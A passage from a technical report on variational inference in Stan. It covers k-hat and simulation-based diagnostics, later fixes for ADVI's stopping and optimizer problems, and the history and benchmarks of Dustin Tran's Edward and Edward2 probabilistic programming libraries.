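Yao and colleagues accept that a variational fit with a bad k-hat can still give good point estimates, even if it describes the whole posterior badly. They offer a second test for this case, based on simulated data. The user draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset from them, fits the model, and records the proportion of the fitted distribution that lies below each parameter's true value. With exact posteriors, these proportions are uniform between 0 and 1 over many repetitions. A lopsided histogram indicates bias, and a U-shaped one indicates intervals that are too narrow.

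Across 1,000 simulated datasets for the linear regression, two coefficients showed no significant bias but had U-shaped histograms, and ADVI overestimated the noise level. For eight schools, ADVI overestimated τ in the usual form and underestimated it in the rewritten form, even though the rewritten form passes the k-hat threshold. The test measures average behaviour over datasets that the model could generate, so ADVI can pass it and still be inaccurate on a particular dataset. The test also requires many fits.

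Held-out scores can even improve as the approximation gets worse. When Yao and colleagues raised the correlation between the predictors in a logistic regression from 0 to 0.99, the approximation generally deteriorated, but its held-out score improved because correlated predictors made the outcomes easier to predict. This may be acceptable for prediction, but not for interpreting coefficients.

k-hat can also be wrong in the reassuring direction. Suppose 80% of the posterior lies in one narrow peak and 20% in another far away. A Gaussian that fits the larger peak exactly has nearly constant ratios wherever it draws samples, so k-hat is about zero and the missing fifth goes unnoticed. Starting several runs from widely spread points can reveal the second peak.

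In high dimensions, k-hat can seem too strict because small errors in many unknowns add up. For ten Gaussian unknowns with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the best mean-field approximation has a theoretical k of 0.79, although it gives each unknown 76% of its true variance. Yao and colleagues argue that k-hat correctly reflects how well the approximation matches the joint distribution. But a user who cares about only one unknown at a time may reject a usable fit because of it.

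### Better stopping and more accurate averages

Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2020), a group that included Vehtari, offered the most direct repair for early stopping in *Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference*. They began with regressions whose posteriors were exactly Gaussian, so all the remaining error came from the optimizer. The error grew with dimension. Noisy gradients keep each parameter of the approximation fluctuating around its best value, and if K parameters each have a typical error α, the total distance from the optimum is about α√K. A full-rank Gaussian has so many parameters that small errors in each can ruin the fit.

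Their remedy treats the optimizer's path like a Markov chain. They run the optimizer until a standard MCMC check finds that the parameters have stopped drifting, then average the later values so that the bouncing cancels out. They stop when the estimated error of that average is small enough, instead of using the change in the ELBO. They tested the method with full-rank Gaussians, using the common optimizer RMSprop in place of ADVI's step-size rule. The table compares k-hat for the last value under the old stopping rule with k-hat for the average under the new one.

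| Model | Old rule, last value | New rule, average |
|---|---|---|
| Boston regression | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Wine regression | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Concrete regression | 2.65 | 0.09 |
| Eight schools, usual form | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Eight schools, rewritten | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Radon levels in homes | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, 100 digit images | 32.6 | 10.6 |

The three regressions improved greatly but took two to three times as many iterations. For eight schools in its usual form, k-hat stayed above 0.7, as one would expect when the Gaussian approximation itself is the problem. Averaging without the new stopping rule could make the approximation worse. It raised k-hat to 11.2 for the Boston regression because the average included values from before the optimizer had settled.

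Welandawe, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Robust, Automated, and Accurate Black-box Variational Inference*, extended this approach to the step size. Their method keeps the step size fixed until the parameters stop drifting, averages them, then reduces the step size and repeats. In theory, reducing the step size by a factor of 100 cuts the error of a single value about tenfold and the bias of the average about a hundredfold. The method stops when the predicted gain in accuracy no longer justifies the predicted computing time.

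### Replacing the optimizer or the Gaussian

Agrawal, Sheldon and Domke (2020), in *Advances in Black-Box VI*, tested several changes on 30 models from Stan's library. Their implementation of full-rank ADVI diverged in at least one of three trials on 10 of the models. Stan compares step scales using a short run of each, so they tried running Adam, a popular optimizer, for 30,000 iterations at each of five step sizes and keeping the best result. This raised the ELBO by at least one nat, the unit of natural logarithms, on almost 20% of the models. However, the search requires 15 million evaluations of the log density per model, at 100 per iteration.

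They also addressed the Gaussian's limits. One change draws ten values from the finished approximation and keeps one at random, with probabilities proportional to the importance ratios. It gained at least one nat on 30% of the models and never hurt. Another change passes Gaussian draws through a series of invertible neural networks, called a normalizing flow, to produce distributions with other shapes. It gained at least one nat on about half of the models, but a flow needs more memory and computation than a Gaussian. The combined method beat ADVI by at least one nat on at least half of the models in every trial.

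King suggested in 2016 that ADVI might need a quasi-Newton method, which uses successive gradients to estimate the curvature of the log density and so corrects for badly scaled parameters. Pathfinder, published in 2022 by Lu Zhang, Carpenter, Gelman and Vehtari, runs a quasi-Newton optimizer towards a peak of the posterior, builds a Gaussian from the estimated curvature at each point along the way, and keeps the one with the best ELBO. It can also combine several runs by importance resampling. In the 2022 paper's tests, Pathfinder needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer evaluations of the density and gradient than ADVI. Stan now offers it as a separate method.

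*Black Box Variational Inference with a Deterministic Objective*, by Ryan Giordano, Martin Ingram and Tamara Broderick, removes the noise instead. Their method, DADVI, draws 30 random values z at the start and uses the same 30 at every iteration. The estimated ELBO becomes a function with no randomness, so a standard optimizer can use the function's curvature and detect when it has reached the maximum. Reusing the values introduces a fixed sampling error, which the user can estimate afterwards.

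An exact maximum also makes it possible to correct mean-field variances. If we add a small multiple t of one unknown to the log posterior and refit, the rate at which the fitted means change with t estimates that unknown's covariances with the others. This estimate is exact for a Gaussian posterior, because mean-field ADVI gets the means right even when its variances are wrong. The correction would recover the true variances in the ADVI paper's two-dimensional test. Giordano and colleagues found that DADVI with this correction was typically faster and more accurate than standard ADVI.

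DADVI does not work well with full-rank Gaussians in high dimensions. With fewer draws than unknowns, the covariance can stretch without limit in a direction that none of the draws covers. This raises the entropy without lowering the rest of the estimated ELBO. The number of draws must therefore grow with the number of unknowns.

### Tests in 2026, and ADVI's place in Stan

Default settings were still causing errors in 2026. Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026), in *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, fitted a model with one Gaussian unknown and a known posterior in three Python systems. PyMC's default version of ADVI settled on a standard deviation about 5% too large and stayed there for more than a million iterations. Using 100 draws per gradient instead of one, or switching to Adam, removed the bias.

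A likely explanation is that PyMC divides each gradient by the size of recent gradients, including the current one. Near the optimum, the gradient for the standard deviation is usually small and positive but occasionally large and negative. The division shrinks the large negative gradients most, so the steps no longer average to zero at the correct value. Stan also includes the current gradient in its scaling, so it may have the same bias, but Andersen and colleagues did not test Stan.

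In *Large-scale empirical tuning and comparison of default optimizers for variational inference*, Campbell, Huggins and colleagues (2026) looked for an optimizer that needs no tuning. They ran 56 algorithms on 1,092 problems built from 146 posteriors. The problems included variational fits and simpler searches for a posterior's peak. Adam with a step size of 0.0001 was perhaps the best single choice, yet it ranked first on only about 7% of the problems. Running five methods side by side and keeping the best result rarely failed and came close to the best performance observed. The study measured how well each algorithm optimized its objective, not how close the resulting approximations were to the posterior.

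Stan's documented defaults for ADVI do not include these repairs. The command-line guide still lists a tolerance of 0.01, the setting that gave a k-hat of 4.4 in the linear regression. The output King posted from R in January 2016 was labeled "EXPERIMENTAL ALGORITHM" and included a recommendation to use sampling for final inferences. The guide's sample output still includes the warning about instability, but part of that sample comes from version 2.23, so the newest release may print something different. The reference manual's chapter on variational inference has no such warning, and it recommends a single draw per gradient as the most efficient choice.

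## From ADVI to Edward and deep probabilistic programming

ADVI had two limits that Tran's other work addressed. Its Gaussian approximation fits many posteriors badly, and Stan's users could not write their own approximating family or change the algorithm. Tran worked on richer approximations alongside ADVI. Tran's homepage lists *Copula Variational Inference*, a method for capturing dependence between unknowns, under 2015, and hierarchical variational models and the variational Gaussian process under 2016, the year of the ADVI preprint. Kucukelbir and colleagues mention both 2016 methods in the ADVI paper's discussion.

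### Approximations richer than a Gaussian

A hierarchical variational model, which Ranganath, Tran and Blei introduced, starts from a mean-field approximation and makes its parameters λ random:

q(θ) = ∫ q(λ) · ∏ᵢ q(θᵢ | λᵢ) dλ

In an example with two unknowns, λ is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability. Given λ, the unknowns are independent Gaussians with means λ₁ and λ₂ and standard deviation 0.5. Averaged over λ, they have a correlation of 0.8 and their joint distribution has two peaks. Full-rank ADVI can represent the correlation but not the two peaks, and mean-field ADVI can represent neither.

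The variational Gaussian process is a more flexible model of the same kind. Tran (2020), in *Probabilistic Programming for Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives three steps for generating a draw:

1. Draw an input ξ from a standard Gaussian.
2. For each unknown, draw a random function from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A set of adjustable input-output pairs anchors these functions.
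3. Evaluate all the functions at the same ξ, use the results as the parameters of a mean-field distribution, and draw the unknowns from it.

The unknowns become correlated because their functions share an input. Fitting the approximation means adjusting the anchoring pairs and the smoothness of the functions.

Tran proves that this family can come as close as desired, in KL divergence, to any posterior with finitely many unknowns and a continuous quantile function. As with a single unknown, a perfect transformation exists that turns standard Gaussian draws into exact posterior draws, and the random functions can concentrate around it. The theorem guarantees that good settings exist, but not that an optimizer will find them. Full-rank ADVI had already failed to find a good Gaussian in the mesquite regression. The approximation's density also has no formula, so Tran can't compute the ELBO directly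 and instead maximizes a looser bound, which requires fitting an auxiliary distribution as well.

The evidence for both methods comes from neural networks that generate images. Tran reports that the variational Gaussian process achieved the best results to date on two such models. In *Deep Probabilistic Programming* (2017), Tran, Hoffman and colleagues fitted a model of handwritten digits with 50 hidden variables per image and measured the negative log-likelihood of held-out images, where lower is better. A mean-field Gaussian scored 88.2, a normalizing flow 85.8 and a hierarchical variational model 85.4. These figures are upper bounds, so an improvement may reflect a better model, a tighter bound or both. Like ADVI's speed tests, these scores don't establish that the posterior intervals are accurate.

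### Changing the measure of closeness

Adji Dieng, Tran and colleagues took another route in *Variational Inference via χ-Upper Bound Minimization* (2017). They replaced the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is

E[(p(θ | x) / q(θ))²] − 1

with the average taken under q. Squaring the ratio makes it very costly for q to give too little probability to a region the posterior favours. Tran's homepage accordingly describes the resulting approximations as "overdispersed". In the two-dimensional test from the ADVI paper, where the true variances were 0.28 and 0.31, the mean-field Gaussian with the smallest chi-squared divergence would have variances of about 0.37 and 0.41. Its intervals would be too wide, whereas mean-field ADVI's were too narrow.

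The method also gives an upper bound on the log evidence, log p(x), whereas ADVI gives only a lower bound, the ELBO. It finds the upper bound by minimizing ½ · log E[(p(x, θ)/q(θ))²], which is never less than log p(x). If the two bounds are close, the ELBO can't be improved much. In practice, both have to be estimated from random draws, and taking the logarithm of an average biases the estimated upper bound downwards.

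Yao and colleagues object that this objective can be infinite when q is Gaussian and the posterior has heavy tails, because a Gaussian density falls off so quickly that the squared ratio grows faster than q shrinks. An estimate from a finite number of draws is still finite, so the user may not notice the problem. Even without heavy tails, the objective is infinite for a single Gaussian unknown if q has at most half the posterior's variance, and it is also infinite at mean-field ADVI's solution to the two-dimensional test. The chi-squared method addresses ADVI's narrow intervals, but it is least dependable on posteriors that a Gaussian fits badly.

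### Edward: the user writes the approximation

Tran's second line of work was software. Tran, Kucukelbir and colleagues (2016) introduced *Edward*, a Python library named after the statistician George Edward Pelham Box. It follows what they call Box's loop, in which the user builds a model, infers its unknowns from data, criticizes the fit, then revises the model and repeats. Edward runs on TensorFlow, Google's library for numerical computation, which supplies automatic differentiation and can use graphics processors (GPUs).

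One of their examples shows how this differs from ADVI. A child flips a coin ten times, gets two heads, and wants to know the probability θ of heads. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior is a Beta(3, 9) distribution, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.120. In Stan, the user writes only the model:

```
data { array[10] int<lower=0, upper=1> x; }
parameters { real<lower=0, upper=1> theta; }
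model {
  theta ~ beta(1, 1);
  x ~ bernoulli(theta);
}
```

The user then runs the compiled program with the word "variational" and the name of the data file. ADVI transforms θ to the log-odds scale, fits a Gaussian there, and stops automatically. The best such Gaussian gives θ a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.123.

In Edward, using the syntax of early 2017, the user also writes the approximation and names the algorithm:

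```
theta = Beta(a=1.0, b=1.0)
x = Bernoulli(p=tf.ones(10) * theta)

qtheta = Beta(a=tf.nn.softplus(tf.Variable(1.0)),
              b=tf.nn.softplus(tf.Variable(1.0)))
inference = ed.KLqp({theta: qtheta}, data={x: flips})
inference.run(n_iter=1000)
```

The first two lines define the model. The next statement defines a Beta approximation with two adjustable parameters, which the softplus function log(1 + exp(v)) keeps positive. KLqp minimizes the same divergence as ADVI. To sample from the posterior instead, the user would replace `qtheta` with an object that stores draws, and KLqp with a Monte Carlo algorithm.

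Unlike ADVI's family, the one chosen here contains the exact posterior, but the user had to know that a Beta distribution was suitable and keep the approximation between 0 and 1. A Beta also lacks the Gaussian's simple change of variables, so the fit may need the noisier gradient of the 2014 black-box method. The extra work grows with the model. In the library's introductory example, a small neural network, the user writes separate Gaussian approximations for two weight matrices and two sets of biases, all of which ADVI would have constructed automatically.

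Edward includes predictive checks for model criticism, which simulate new datasets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. The coin data contain a run of seven tails. About 30% of datasets simulated from the exact posterior would contain a run at least that long, so this check gives no reason to doubt that the flips are independent. Predictive checks test the model, whereas the "fake data" checks that the ADVI paper recommends test the inference algorithm.

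### Random variables and inference as separate objects

The 2017 paper *Deep Probabilistic Programming*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, describes Edward's design. Each random variable is an object that can compute its log density and produce samples. Inference is also an object, which takes pairs of unknowns and their approximations, along with the data. Tran and colleagues write that there is "no distinct 'model' or 'inference' block". A program can therefore infer part of a model, or use a fitted posterior as a component of a new one.

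Edward can also combine algorithms. For a mixture model, one inference object updates the cluster labels with the centres fixed, a second updates the centres with the labels fixed, and a loop alternates between them. The labels are discrete, so in Stan the user would have to sum them out first.

Edward's treatment of minibatches addresses the slowness Tran had explained to Stan users fitting topic models. The user writes the model for a minibatch of M items out of N and has Edward multiply by N/M the log densities of the data and of the unknowns that belong to single items, but not those of shared unknowns. Tran and colleagues credit the approach to earlier work on stochastic variational inference by Hoffman, Blei and others.

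### What the speed benchmark compared

In the abstract of the 2017 paper, Tran and colleagues report that Edward is at least 35 times faster than Stan on a logistic regression. They used a dataset with 581,012 observations and 54 predictors, and ran 100 iterations of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with ten gradient steps per iteration. The computer had an Intel i7-5930K processor, listed as 12-core, and an NVIDIA Titan X GPU.

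| System | Hardware | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten NumPy | 1 CPU | 534 |
| Stan | 1 CPU | 171 |
| PyMC3 | 12 CPUs | 30.0 |
| Edward | 12 CPUs | 8.2 |
| Handwritten TensorFlow | GPU | 5.0 |
| Edward | GPU | 4.9 |

The factor of 35 compares Edward on a GPU with Stan on one core. Without the GPU, Edward was 21 times faster, but it used 12 cores, so its advantage per core would be only about 1.7 if the work divided perfectly among them. Edward also used single-precision arithmetic, while Stan supports only double precision. Tran and colleagues disclose these differences and explain that Stan uses extra cores to run several chains at once. They excluded compilation time, which would have made Stan's result worse. An earlier version of the paper reported 361 seconds for PyMC3, 12 times the corrected figure, because of a bug in PyMC3's handling of single precision.

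The benchmark measures how quickly each system can evaluate gradients for a large regression. It doesn't involve ADVI or NUTS, or measure how long either system takes to reach an accurate posterior, which the settings would hardly have allowed. With a step size of 0.5/N, ten steps cover a distance of about 0.000009 at typical speed. If the predictors were standardized, each coefficient's posterior standard deviation would be at least 0.0026, some 300 times larger, so 100 iterations would barely have moved the chain. The result supports using GPUs for models dominated by matrix multiplication, but is little help in choosing a system for a small hierarchical model.

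### Edward2

Edward could represent programs with recursion, but its designers did not know how to make inference flexible for such programs, and it could not run NUTS. In *Simple, Distributed, and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming* (2018), Tran, Hoffman and colleagues presented Edward2, a simpler system that keeps Edward's random variables but drops its inference objects. In Edward2, models and inference algorithms are both ordinary Python functions.

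Tracing connects them by letting a user intercept each random variable as the program creates it. The core of the tracing code takes ten lines. To compute a log joint density, a tracer sets each variable to a supplied value and adds up the log probabilities. For the coin model with θ = 0.25, the prior contributes 0 and the flips contribute 2·log 0.25 + 8·log 0.75, which totals −5.07. Apart from the Jacobian term, this is the quantity ADVI needs from a Stan program.

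Because an inference algorithm is now ordinary numerical code, a program can differentiate through it. In one example from the thesis, a variational fit of 500 steps multiplies each gradient by a matrix that rescales the parameters. A second loop improves the matrix by differentiating the result of the whole fit. This suggests a way to learn a correction for poor scaling, one of ADVI's main weaknesses. Tran reports no experiment with the method, however, and does not present it as a fix for ADVI.

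The scaling tests used two image generators on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Throughput rose linearly from 1 to 256 chips, by about 1.4 images per second per chip for one model and 7.5 for the other. Each processor core handled one image at a time, so adding chips also enlarged the batch. The tests therefore show that communication between chips did not become a bottleneck, but not that training finishes 256 times sooner.

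Tran and colleagues also reported that NUTS ran 100 times faster than in Stan and 37 times faster than in PyMC3. The thesis gives the time per gradient step on the same regression dataset.

| System | Hardware | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| PyMC3 | CPU | 74.8 |
| Edward2 | CPU | 68.4 |
| Edward2 | 1 GPU | 9.7 |
| Edward2 | 8 GPUs | 2.3 |

By these figures, Edward2 on eight GPUs was about 33 times as fast as PyMC3, slightly below the stated 37, but on a CPU it was only 1.1 times as fast. Nearly all of the gain came from the GPUs, which Edward2 made accessible. The thesis omits Stan from both this benchmark and the 2017 one, although its discussion mentions speedups of up to 100 times over other systems.

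### How Edward relates to ADVI

Tran, Kucukelbir and Blei co-wrote both the ADVI article and the paper that introduced Edward. Hoffman, co-inventor of NUTS, co-wrote *Deep Probabilistic Programming* and the Edward2 paper, and hosted Tran at Adobe Research and later Google to work on Edward. In the thesis, Tran thanks Gelman for the invitation to join the Stan team and Kucukelbir for being welcoming "as we worked together on variational inference for Stan". Tran and colleagues also thank Stan's developers for extensive feedback on Edward's language.

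The techniques that Edward and ADVI share are weaker evidence of ADVI's influence. Both minimize the KL divergence and use the reparameterization gradient, but ADVI had also taken these from earlier work. Edward also uses the softplus function, which is the inverse of the transformation that outperformed the logarithm in the ADVI paper. But Edward's example applies softplus to the standard deviations of the approximation, and the function was already common in neural networks.

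In the thesis, Tran places ADVI, with BUGS and NUTS, in a tradition of automated inference for applied scientists. He describes Edward as having "effectively the opposite theme", flexible inference for people who study the algorithms themselves. He adds that automated inference could be built as a layer on top of such a system.

The Edward papers and Tran's thesis give several reasons for a design in which users control the approximation and the optimizer, chiefly large datasets, neural networks and research on new algorithms. They don't cite ADVI's failures as a reason, though the timing would allow it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Edward's code repository to 10 February 2016, shortly after the rats example and three weeks before the ADVI preprint. In the thesis, Tran introduces the chapters on new methods as research that Edward made possible, but one of those methods,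 the variational Gaussian process, first appeared as a preprint in November 2015, before the repository existed.

### Maintenance, and Tran's later work

Tran no longer maintains Edward. Posting as dustin (2018), he said so on 10 October 2018 and pointed to Edward2, in reply to Grisaitis's question about Edward's future in *Status of Edward given Edward2 / TensorFlow Probability*. The last tagged version in nbviewer's listing is 1.3.5.

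Edward2 is still available but largely inactive. Google's *Edward2* page describes it as "a passion project maintained by part-timers" whose stable version rarely changes. Ecosyste.ms recorded an upload to the repository on 3 July 2025, but an automated check that August found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days, so the upload may have gone to a side branch.

Tran was at Google Brain by 2018, became a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and then led post-training at xAI, according to Tran's homepage. In June 2026, Tran reportedly moved to Elorian, a startup. Elorian is building AI to understand images better, according to Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026).
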